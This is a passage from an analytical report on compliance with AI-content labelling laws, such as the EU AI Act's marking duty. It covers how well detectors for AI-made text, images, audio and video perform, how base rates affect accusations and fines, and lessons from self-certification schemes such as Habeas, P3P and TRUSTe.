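Some companies responded quickly. Meta and TikTok both released public detectors in the summer of 2026, according to the broadcasters' association EBU (2026). The EBU also cited a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after they were cropped. Tools for checking text are further behind. In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December, the day the EU's extension for older systems ended, that the public still had no effective way to check text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had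 passed but "disappointed" by the lack of tools.

It is harder to establish whether a mark is good enough. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code, but *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that Article 50 requires neither a shared test nor an independent audit. A company that hasn't signed can use other methods if it can explain and document how they meet the law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A regulator that doubts the explanation has to run its own tests.

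Fines are also recent or suspended in several places. Older AI systems in the EU have had to mark their output only since 2 December 2026. South Korea has promised not to fine anyone until at least 22 January 2027. The audits from August and September 2026 therefore describe companies in the first weeks of the new rules, when many of them had systems that did not yet have to comply in Europe.

Public records of takedowns add little evidence about whether platforms apply the labels. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to an EU database, but the database has no filter for decisions about labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31 percent of Instagram's entries from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned content tagged as synthetic media, and that Instagram had removed or demoted nearly all of it. The entries don't show how much of that content would have been acceptable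 with a label.

### The AI figures beside the email figures

The next table compares the AI results with the email counts. The second column matters most, because a rate for companies can't be compared directly with a rate for posts.

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **AI tools and files** | | |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025 | Image generators that use a machine-readable mark | 19 of 50 (38%) |
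| Same study, own-model companies only | Image generators that use a machine-readable mark | 8 of 10 |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Files from ten popular tools that carry a machine-readable mark | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | Platforms that kept one video's credentials | 0 of 8 |
| **Labels on social media** | | |
| Indicator, autumn 2025 | Known AI posts that platforms labelled | 169 of 516 (33%) |
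| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Known AI posts that platforms labelled | 36 of 59 (61%) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | Deepfakes from risk-related searches with a platform label | 14 of 43 (33%) |
| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI posts that heavy producers on TikTok labelled | About half |
| Capterra, undated | Marketers who say they consistently label AI content | Under a third |
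| **Email** | | |
| MX Logic, 2004 | Filtered spam that met every rule tested | 3% |
| FTC, 2002–2003 | Sampled spam with the "ADV" label | 2% |
| A major internet provider, 2005 | Sexually oriented email with the required label | 25% |
| Arial Software, 2004 | Firms sending newsletters that broke no rule | 33% |
| FTC, 2005 | Top online merchants that honoured every opt-out | 89% |

Every AI rate in the table is higher than the rates for spam, except the survival rate of credentials in The Washington Post's single video. The large AI companies resemble the top online merchants. Marketers resemble the newsletter firms, since most were not trying to deceive anyone but only about a third followed the rules consistently.

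It is harder to predict whether the developers of small image generators will comply. In 2025 only 11 of the 40 tools outside the own-model group used a mark, but no EU rule yet required one. Some of these developers may comply now that they face a fine. The rule may be difficult to enforce against others, because only three of the 40 providers found through web and app searches were based in an EU country, and a small developer abroad can sell through an app store without a European office. App stores could make enforcement easier by refusing tools that don't mark their output, much as Gmail refuses bulk mail without authentication.

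Deepfakes made to deceive are probably the most similar to spam, but the 33 percent labelling rate doesn't measure them separately. The experts counted any realistic fake that could mislead a viewer, whatever its maker intended. Some were presumably jokes or illustrations whose makers would have accepted a label. If those makers labelled their fakes more often than the deceivers did, fewer than 33 percent of the deliberately deceptive fakes were labelled.

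AI labels also fail mainly at the platforms, whereas spam went unlabelled because senders never wrote the label. In the September 2026 uploads, 15 of the 17 files arrived with a readable signal, but the platforms left 23 of the 59 posts unlabelled. A handful of companies could correct much of that by reading each other's marks consistently, while no small group of companies could have made spammers write "ADV".

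### Whether rates rose after marking became compulsory

Platform labelling improved between autumn 2025 and September 2026, but much of the change came before the EU duty began on 2 August. Four of the five platforms in Indicator's tests had improved by March. YouTube introduced a new internal detection system in May, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of videos with labels rose sharply among those uploaded from July onwards.

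The companies may have been preparing for the law. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) described the rules as a shift that platforms had been "bracing for" since YouTube's change. A simple comparison of July with September would miss any such preparations. It could also overstate the law's effect by including improvements that the platforms would have made anyway in response to complaints about low-quality AI videos.

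The share of all posts with an AI label also rose steadily with upload date, but this doesn't prove that compliance rose. If AI posts grow from 10 to 20 percent of a feed and the platform keeps labelling half of them, labelled posts grow from 5 to 10 percent of the feed.

Most large providers already marked their images in 2025, so that rate had little room to rise. The law's clearest effects are on text watermarks and public detectors, which several companies introduced only around the time the duties began. Its effect on small image generators could be the most informative. Now that the EU's extension for older systems has ended, repeating the 2025 survey of 50 tools would measure that effect.

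## Whether unlabelled AI content can be detected

Anyone who opened a spam message in 2004 could see that it was an advertisement without the required notice, and the hard part for authorities was finding the sender. An unlabelled AI image, however, may look like an ordinary photograph. Even if the person who posted it used their own name, authorities have no breach to pursue unless they can show that AI made the image.

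How reliably software can detect unlabelled AI content depends on the medium. By late 2026 the best detectors recognised plain AI-written prose nearly every time and rarely flagged human writing by mistake. Detectors for images and video missed many or most of the realistic fakes in recent tests, and audio detectors performed poorly on heavily compressed speech. Even a small error rate becomes a problem as labelling improves, because human-made items then make up more of the unlabelled content left to check.

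### How detectors work

Many detectors are neural network classifiers, which engineers train on human-made and AI-made items to tell the two apart. Like a watermark decoder, the network gives each new item a score, which is compared with a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more AI items through. The approach works in any medium, but engineers can train the network only on output from the generators they have at the time, and a newer generator may leave different traces.

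Other detectors measure a statistical trace directly. In text, this is usually predictability. A language model reads the passage and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. If the *N* tokens had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the average surprise is

−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*.

With natural logarithms, a passage scores 0.69 if a language model gave each token a 50 percent chance, and 3.0 if it gave each a 5 percent chance. AI text tends to score low because language models mostly pick likely words. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports an average of 2.14 for AI-written Czech passages and 3.30 for the human-written passages they imitated. But thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, so a detector that relied on this score alone would mistake a lot of formal human prose for AI text. A detector called Binoculars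 reduces the problem by comparing the score with how unlikely one language model's predictions for the same passage are according to another model.

AI-generated audio has its own traces. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), for example, examines statistics of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract.

General-purpose AI models can also act as detectors without special training. A user gives the model a text or picture, asks whether AI made it and gets an answer with reasons. Trained classifiers usually don't provide reasons.

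A provider that can recognise its own output needs none of these methods. It could log everything its system generates, or store a fingerprint of each file, and search those records when an investigator asks. A match would be much better evidence than a judgement about style. But a model run on someone's own computer leaves no record with any provider, and even large providers may not keep one. The law firm Freshfields reports that the final EU code makes fingerprinting and internal logging optional, whereas the first draft required them "where necessary".

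### Text that AI wrote from start to finish

Companies that sell text detectors advertise almost perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists their claims, including 99.98 percent accuracy on AI text for Pangram and a 0.08 percent false positive rate for GPTZero.

Independent testing supports much of this for plain AI text. The research group Epoch AI ran the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages that 99 established authors had published before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4 percent), 16 of them fiction. All three caught at least 99 percent of the passages that AI models wrote from a short prompt. Users can make detection less likely with very little effort by having the model imitate an author. When the models did this from five sample passages, the detectors missed 10 to 18 percent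 of the results, and about a quarter of the scientific writing.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI-text detector Pangram with general-purpose models on 36,427 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, though Epoch AI's results support the same conclusion. General-purpose models have improved quickly at this task. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly judged who had written the prose 55 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

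These results apply to good tools and passages of reasonable length. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages of under 50 words, which would include many social media posts. Free tools can be much worse. Open-source detectors mistook up to 78 percent of human text for AI writing, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of research at the same university.

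### The bias against non-native writers

The best-known evidence against text detectors comes from a 2023 study that tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. According to Al Ali and colleagues, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of the Chinese students' essays as AI-generated, but only 5.1 percent of the Americans'. The Chinese students had used a narrower range of words, which made their sentences more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) adds that when the researchers had ChatGPT improve the students' word choices, the detectors flagged far fewer essays.

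Later work found that the bias depends on the language and the detector. Al Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of detector in Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Learners of Czech have a small vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable, but they also make many grammatical errors, which make it less predictable overall.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on English manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT. Four detectors flagged fewer than 1 percent of the manuscripts, while six flagged more than 85 percent. Corrections by a native-speaking editor raised one detector's false positive rate from 25 to 32 percent and cut another's from 17 to 8 percent, although the author and the content stayed the same. The study had no group of native writers, so it can't measure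 bias between the groups, and it didn't include the commercial detectors that did best elsewhere. But results varied so much between detectors that "an AI detector flagged it" means very little unless the accuser names the detector.

### Images, sound and video

Image detectors often do well on images from generators their developers knew and badly on images from later ones. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called B-Free was 98.9 percent accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early generator, but only 60.2 percent accurate on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. It was 72.1 percent accurate on images from the newer GPT-Image-2, so accuracy doesn't depend only on a generator's age.

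Images that have already misled people are even harder to detect. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised image detectors caught an average of 28 percent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the photographs. One of them had averaged 95 percent accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks but scored 61 percent here, with AI images and photographs weighted equally in both figures. General-purpose models did better. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60 percent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the photographs. The benchmark could include only fakes that somebody had already exposed or disclosed, so the rates for undiscovered fakes may differ.

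Some of the general-purpose models' success came from clues around the picture. One model rejected an image of a train because of a visible Sora watermark, then accepted the same image after the researchers cropped the watermark out. Cropping out captions and other surrounding material lowered these models' detection rate by an average of 13 percentage points.

In audio, the main problem is compression. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.3 percent on one set of original recordings and 25.1 percent after heavy compression in ordinary formats such as MP3. Light compression made almost no difference. Newer formats that rebuild the voice with a neural network raised the error rate to 23.5 percent on average and 43.3 percent in the worst case. Training the detector on all of these formats barely changed the average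 error on the newer ones and raised the error on the original recordings to 18 percent. The detector had apparently learned to treat signs of compression as signs of a fake, which would make it more likely to flag genuine voice messages that an app had compressed.

Detection results are worst for video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and similar events and used nine generators to continue the scene from each clip's first frame. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of the real clips, seven established detectors caught 3 to 8 percent of the fakes, depending on the generator, which is about as good as flagging clips at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 63 percent accuracy on a test where guessing would score 50. Starting from a real frame made the task unusually hard,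 but it is also a plausible way to fake news footage.

Sharing a video makes detection even harder. Liang and colleagues tested detectors based on multimodal AI models trained to spot fakes. The detectors caught 46 percent of fakes at first, but only 1.4 percent after the researchers simulated what happens to clips on social networks. Human reviewers recognised only 53 percent of the videos from commercial generators.

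### Work that is only partly AI-made

All these tests are simplest when an item is either human or AI, but a lot of real work is a mixture. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded 99 people writing essays and scientific texts, mostly with an AI model's help, so the researchers knew where each word had come from. They counted a text as AI-made if the model had supplied at least half of it, and they counted a detector's verdict of "mixed" as flagging the text as AI. By these rules, Pangram wrongly flagged 15.5 percent of the texts that were less than half AI, and GPTZero 11.5 percent.

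A rule about how people used AI is harder to apply. Dycke and colleagues tested a rule that permitted AI sentences only if they came from requests to polish the language. Both detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the permitted sentences. The detectors had only the finished text, but whether a sentence was permitted depended on what the writer had asked the AI to do.

In practice, a detector's false positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as detections. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on applications from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates when only a verdict of "AI" counted. Counting "mixed" as well raised Pangram's rate much higher but GPTZero's only slightly. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when its less confident verdicts also counted.

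The share of a picture that AI changed can be a poor guide to how misleading the picture is. One image in Yu and colleagues' collection was a photograph of a shopfront, submitted as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. AI had removed two parked vehicles and changed almost nothing else. No detector both accepted the original as real and rejected the edited version. In 17 of 20 such pairs, most detectors accepted both images.

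### Why better labelling makes accusations less reliable

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 items, of which AI made 100,000, and runs a detector on every item that has no label. The detector catches 90 percent of AI items and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-made ones. These rates are realistic for text. *MELD* (2026) reports that GPTZero caught 93 percent of AI text at the same false positive rate, in a test that included attempts to disguise the text.

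When more AI items are labelled, the detector doesn't wrongly accuse more people, but a larger share of its accusations are wrong. If 1 percent of the 100,000 AI items carry a label, 99,000 don't. The detector flags 89,100 of those and 9,000 of the 900,000 human-made items, so about 91 percent of its flags are correct. If 90 percent of the AI items carry a label, 10,000 don't. The detector flags 9,000 of those and the same 9,000 human-made items, so 50 percent of its flags are correct.

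In general, let *a* and *r* again be the AI share of items and the labelling rate, and let *s* now be the share of AI items that the detector catches and *e* its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

*a*(1 − *r*)*s* / (*a*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *a*)*e*).

The next table keeps *a* at 10 percent and *s* at 90 percent.

| Labelling rate | Correct flags if *e* is 1% | If *e* is 0.1% | If *e* is 0.01% |
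|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 99% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

The calculation assumes that unlabelled AI items are as easy to catch as labelled ones. They may be harder, because people who disguise their work are also unlikely to label it.

Published test results give very different outcomes for the same million items when 90 percent of the AI ones carry a label.

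| Detector and test | AI items caught | Human-made items flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, fully AI text (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 0.01% | 9,700 | About 90 | 99% |
| Originality.ai, AI text imitating an author (Epoch AI) | 82% | 3.8% | 8,200 | 34,500 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, circulating images (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6% | 6,000 | 14,100 | 30% |
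| Ten image detectors, average (Yu and colleagues) | 28% | 11.6% | 2,800 | 104,400 | 3% |
| Seven video detectors, commercial generators (Liang and colleagues) | 4.4% | 5% | 440 | 45,000 | 1% |

Picking unlabelled items at random would be right 1.1 percent of the time, so the video detectors add nothing.

Investigators can improve these odds by running the original detector only on items that have drawn credible complaints, which screens out much of the human-made content beforehand. If AI made half of the remaining items, and the detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, about 99 percent of its flags will be correct.

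### Estimating how many people label

A researcher who wants to estimate the labelling rate doesn't need to know which items AI made, only how many. If the detector flags a share *f* of the unlabelled items, the AI share of those items is

(*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

In the example with 90 percent labelled, the detector flags 18,000 of 910,000 unlabelled items, or 1.98 percent. Using the formula, a researcher would estimate that 1.1 percent of the unlabelled items, or 10,000, are AI-generated. Adding the 90,000 labelled items gives the correct labelling rate of 90 percent. A researcher who counted every flagged item as AI-generated would report a rate of 83 percent.

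The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate version of the correction to estimate that 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The study used a free version of Pangram set to a false positive rate of 1 percent on benchmark text, but on web pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. Page templates may have triggered many of these errors. If the real false positive rate in the example were 4.5 percent and the researcher assumed 1 percent, the estimated labelling rate would be 66 percent instead of 90.

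A survey of compliance therefore needs comparable human-made items, such as old pages from the same websites, to measure the false positive rate. It also needs known AI items from current generators. With both, researchers can get a useful estimate even from a mediocre detector, if they publish the error rates and the resulting range. For video, detectors flag real and fake clips at about the same rate, so *s* − *e* is close to zero and the formula gives no useful estimate.

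### Adding a platform label

To label somebody's post, a platform must judge that particular item. A wrong label can make people doubt a genuine photograph, though the platform can remove it later. If 90 percent of AI items already carry a label, and the platform wants 90 percent of the labels it adds to be correct, the detector in the example can have a false positive rate of at most 0.11 percent. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, recommend choosing such a limit first and then looking for a detector that meets it. Of the tools they tested, only Pangram met a limit of 0.5 percent without losing accuracy.

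A label can be worded to reflect any remaining doubt, as China's label for "suspected" AI content is. Even that label amounts to an accusation against the uploader, who needs a way to respond.

China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* describes a lawsuit over a post that a platform's software classified as AI-generated. A user named Tang had posted about 200 words of advice on part-time jobs and learning to drive. The platform hid the post for lacking an AI label and banned Tang for a day. After an appeal to the platform failed, Tang sued for breach of contract.

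The Beijing Internet Court accepted that the platform could check for unlabelled AI content and that users should normally offer some evidence of their own work, such as drafts or source files. But Tang had typed the post directly into the site and had no drafts. The court expected the platform to explain the result because it controlled the software, but the platform couldn't adequately explain it. Its human reviewers had looked for strong signs of emotion, a test the court found unscientific. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation. The platform appealed but withdrew the appeal.

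General-purpose models could help with such explanations because they can quote the passages that led to a verdict, but their reasons aren't always sound. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a mention of a date before 2022 as proof that a human wrote the text. When it used this reasoning on text in which AI had put a person's ideas into words, its accuracy fell from 80 to 35 percent. Running these models on every post would also raise a privacy problem, since Claude Fable 5.2 could identify, from the text alone, the accounts behind 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users.

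### Imposing a fine

A fine needs stronger proof. For 99 percent of flags to be correct in the example with 90 percent labelled, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000. The best text detectors may have reached that level, but existing tests are too small to show it. If a detector makes no errors on *n* independent human-made items, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Epoch AI's 495 passages can rule out only rates above roughly 0.6 percent, and Desai and colleagues' 9,687 texts only rates above 0.03 percent. Showing that the rate is at most 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 human-made items with no errors.

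Someone other than the vendor should run that test, on material like the item in dispute. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) argues that vendors should have to publish independently audited error rates before anyone uses their tools for consequential decisions. It reports that a detector flagged three years of fieldwork by a professor at Renmin University in China as probably AI-generated, and that commercial detectors scored a Chinese classic from the year 675 as more than 50 percent AI. Vendors can also update a detector without notice, so a regulator would have to record which version it used and test that one.

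A second detector can partly corroborate the first if it works differently. Visokay and colleagues ran the free version of Pangram and Binoculars on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. In the example, requiring two such detectors to agree would cut the false flags from 9,000 to 90 while keeping about 8,100 correct ones. Two detectors from the same company would be less useful together. Pangram's free and commercial versions tended to miss the same AI texts.

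Evidence from outside the content is better still. To decide which images belonged in Yu and colleagues' collection, reviewers looked for a creator's admission, the original photograph, a generator's mark or a published investigation of that particular image, rather than relying on a detector. A regulator could ask for the same evidence, along with the provider's logs and the accused person's drafts or camera files. Missing drafts shouldn't count as proof of guilt, since Tang had none either.

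The regulator must also show that the law required a label, since the EU's labelling duty covers only deepfakes and some public-interest text. If a fifth of the unlabelled AI items in the example needed a label, 1,800 of the detector's 18,000 flags, or 10 percent, would be for items that breached the duty.

A fixed percentage threshold for partly AI-made work would be easy to state but would not match that duty. An article that AI drafted and an editor properly reviewed can be exempt, while the shopfront photograph may need a label because two vehicles are missing. A workable rule would depend on what AI changed, whether the change could mislead people about something real, and whether somebody reviewed the text and took responsibility for it. A "mixed" verdict could justify questioning the publisher on these points, but not imposing a fine.

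## What self-certification needs in order to be believed

When software can't tell whether AI made an image or a text, viewers and regulators often have to rely on the producer's word. Self-certification is a producer's declaration about its content or its compliance, which others accept without checking first. Villegas Bravo gives the example of an advertisement with a line saying it is AI-generated. She contrasts this with a watermark, which ties the content to an AI system. A company's statement that its system follows the marking rules is also self-certification.

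Once the law requires labels, someone who publishes a deepfake without one implies that it is real. A believable scheme therefore has to discourage people from omitting required labels as well as from making false declarations.

### When a declaration carries information

A declaration should raise a reader's confidence only if honest producers make it more often than dishonest ones do. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives this test from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

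Suppose 900 of 1,000 publishers are honest, and some of the 1,000 state that they label all their AI content. If 80 percent of both the honest and the dishonest publishers make the statement, 720 of the 800 who make it are honest. That is 90 percent, the same as among all publishers, so the statement is no evidence of honesty. If 80 percent of the honest publishers but only 10 percent of the dishonest ones make it, 720 of 730, or 99 percent, are honest. But if the statement appeals more to publishers with something to hide, and 30 percent of the honest ones and 80 percent of the dishonest ones make it, the honest share falls to 77 percent, and readers should trust a publisher less for making it.

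Incentives largely determine which of these happens. Let *B* be what a producer gains when others believe the declaration, *C* what an honest producer spends to make it, *p* the chance of a penalty for a false one, and *F* the size of that penalty. If producers care only about money, honest ones declare and dishonest ones don't when

*C* < *B* < *p* × *F*.

Suppose an illustrator can charge an extra $200 for a picture by declaring it hand-made, and keeping drafts as proof costs $20. Honest illustrators gain $180 by declaring. If a false declaration carries a 5 percent chance of a $1,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $50, so cheats will make the declaration too. If the chance is 30 percent, the expected penalty is $300, which is more than the extra $200, so they won't. False silence is deterred under the condition given earlier for labelling, *L* < *p* × *F*, where *L* is what the label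 would cost the producer.

### Habeas: a large penalty for forgers, if anyone could find them

Habeas, an American anti-spam company founded in 2002, tried to make *F* very large. Its customers added several lines to the hidden header of each email. According to Infopackets' *How Haiku can prevent Spam*, the first three lines were a haiku and later ones stated that the sender vouched for the message. The Irish Times' *US attorney looks for poetic justice in fight against spam* explains that copyright would not normally protect header text this short, but it does protect poetry. The lines also contained a trademark. Habeas could therefore sue a spammer who copied them, and The Register (2003) quoted its threat to seek "$1 million and more".

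According to eWeek, individuals could use the haiku for free, while companies paid $200 a year. Montanaro (2003), in *FYI*, passed on a report that the haiku lowered a message's SpamAssassin score by six points, which made the filter less likely to class it as spam.

Some lawsuits succeeded. Internet News' *Habeas Settles Another Affiliate Spam Suit* reported that the company Avalend settled and agreed to close the account of William Carson, a marketer whom Habeas accused of using the haiku to get past filters. In April 2004 Habeas won $104,103 from Carson and a court order against further use of its mark, according to *Spam Fighter Habeas Wins One* (2004). A spammer who expected to gain $10,000 from the haiku, and to pay $104,103 if he lost in court, would have needed at least a 9.6 percent chance of losing to be deterred.

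But the mark was plain text that anyone could copy. In January 2004 a spammer whom Habeas could not identify put it in emails promoting online pharmacies, and the complaints went to Habeas (The Register, *Beware the Habeas Joe Job*, 2004). For that spammer, *p* was close to zero as long as nobody could trace the messages. The scheme had a real benefit and a real penalty, but it didn't verify the sender's identity before a filter granted the benefit.

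### P3P: a benefit for any declaration, true or false

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a 2002 web standard, let websites describe their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. Its short version, the *compact policy*, was a string of three- and four-letter codes about the site's cookies (small files a site stores on a visitor's computer). TEL, for example, meant the site might use visitors' data for telephone marketing.

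Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these policies to decide which cookies to accept. By default, it rejected third-party cookies, such as those from advertising networks, if they came without a compact policy or if the third party disclosed in its policy that it collected identifying data without giving users a choice. Sites therefore had the same strong reason to send a policy whether or not it was true.

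*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) used software to check compact policies from 33,139 websites for invalid codes, missing required codes and codes that contradicted each other. It found at least one of these errors on 11,176 sites, or 34 percent. Amazon's entire policy was "AMZN", which is not a valid code, and Facebook's in 2009 was "HONK". Internet Explorer ignored codes it didn't recognise and never checked for missing ones, so about 98 percent of the faulty policies still got their cookies accepted.

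Some of the errors were typing mistakes, but many sites had copied a policy just to satisfy the browser. One faulty string, which Microsoft's support site had recommended as a workaround, appeared 2,756 times. Another, from a technology blog, appeared 4,360 times and contained none of the errors that the software could detect. The researchers examined 30 of the sites that used it and found that 15 had no readable privacy policy and none of the other 15 had a policy that properly matched the string. The true share of inaccurate declarations was therefore probably well above 34 percent.

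P3P lacked both checking and penalties. The FTC had taken action over deceptive privacy policies written for people, but never over one written for browsers. Leon and colleagues expected that there would have been fewer errors if Internet Explorer had rejected faulty policies, but warned that sites might have switched to false statements that were harder to detect. The metadata in an AI-generated file is also a short statement for software to read, and a platform that checks only its format could accept a false one, as Internet Explorer did.

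### TRUSTe: a seal that attracted the wrong sites

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year and relied heavily on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. Edelman checked how trustworthy TRUSTe's customers were using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each website with a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on test computers to look for spyware.

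Among about half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest, so the seal was a slight warning sign. Edelman found the same pattern after controlling for a site's popularity and type, and when looking only at sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups. Economists call it *adverse selection* when the people keenest to join a scheme are the ones it should keep out. The fee did not prevent this, because honest and dishonest sites paid on the same terms.

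TRUSTe seldom punished its members. Edelman cites only two revocations in its first ten years, and TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to make changes first, but those figures don't show that it rejected the right applicants. A better objection to Edelman is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised, such as a low volume of email. Edelman answered that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

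The Better Business Bureau's competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, evaluated applicants in more detail. Three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites. That gap is too small to prove that the stricter checks worked. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new ones.

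### Influencers: known people who stayed silent

EU consumer law requires influencers to disclose when a post is advertising, much as Article 50 requires deployers to label deepfakes. The European Commission's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* (2024) reports on a check of 576 influencers by authorities in 22 member states, Norway and Iceland. Ninety-seven percent had posted commercial content, but only 20 percent consistently disclosed it. Some of the other 80 percent disclosed some of their advertisements, so the share of advertisements labelled may have been higher than 20 percent.

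Many influencers used unclear wording. CDE Almería's *Only 1 in 5 influencers consistently disclose their advertising content on social media* reports that 38 percent did not use the platforms' own labels, such as Instagram's "paid partnership", and that some just thanked the brand. Thirty percent gave no company details such as an email or postal address. Even so, influencers depend on followers who recognise them, so most should be far easier to find than a spammer.

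The more likely problem is that influencers usually had more to lose by disclosing advertisements than by staying silent. A recommendation is probably more persuasive if it doesn't look like an advertisement, and an influencer who omits the notice keeps that advantage until somebody checks. After the check, national authorities were to contact 358 of the influencers for further investigation, according to Eunews. But an influencer may still lose less from an occasional inspection and a letter than from labelling every post.

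### What signing the EU code proves

Most large AI providers have now made a similar promise by signing the EU's code of practice. The code came out on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*), and on 9 July the Commission published its opinion that the code adequately covers the legal duties (European Outdoor Group, *EC unveils final Code of Practice on AI-generated content*). The European Commission's (2026) list has grown to 95 signatories for the code's section on providers and 192 for its section on deployers.

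Joining the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content is easy. As the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains, a senior executive signs a form and emails it in. The company must accept every commitment in the section it signs. In return, regulators concentrate on whether it follows the code, while companies that don't sign may face more requests for information. The company gets these advantages before any authority has tested how it marks AI-generated content.

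The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Providers that sign it promise to add both signed metadata and a watermark to most media, and to test whether these work. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they test against their own, and they may choose whether to involve outside experts. They must show authorities their documentation on request, but the final measures on testing don't require them to publish their results. WITNESS (2026) had called for stronger public reporting requirements in its comments on an earlier draft.

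One commitment does help outsiders check on providers, by requiring them to give regulators, journalists and independent researchers free access to their detection tools, with no limit on requests. A researcher could generate 1,000 files, crop and compress them, and measure how many the provider's tool still recognises. TRUSTe's critics needed another company's data to do anything similar.

Early evidence suggests that a company's signature is a poor guide to whether its well-known tool marks its output. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten tools in September 2026, and only those from Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to companies on the Commission's list. All three added machine-readable marks, but so did six of the other seven. Meta's files carried metadata but not signed Content Credentials, which IPTC (2026) considers the only technology that meets the code's requirement for signed metadata.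 This was not necessarily a breach, because the extension for older systems was still in effect.

Companies' public statements about the code are weaker evidence than the signature. Massin (2026) wrote in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Google was signing to support "the responsible use of AI in Europe", but a company whose watermark failed half the time could write the same thing.

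### The US bill's safe harbour and its ban on false labels

The *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Brian Schatz introduced in the U.S. Senate, would give companies more protection than the EU code does. The text released at its introduction leaves the bill number and committee blank. Providers would have to add a visible label and a machine-readable mark to realistic AI images, video and audio. Large platforms would have to show viewers that marked content came from AI, and could not remove the mark.

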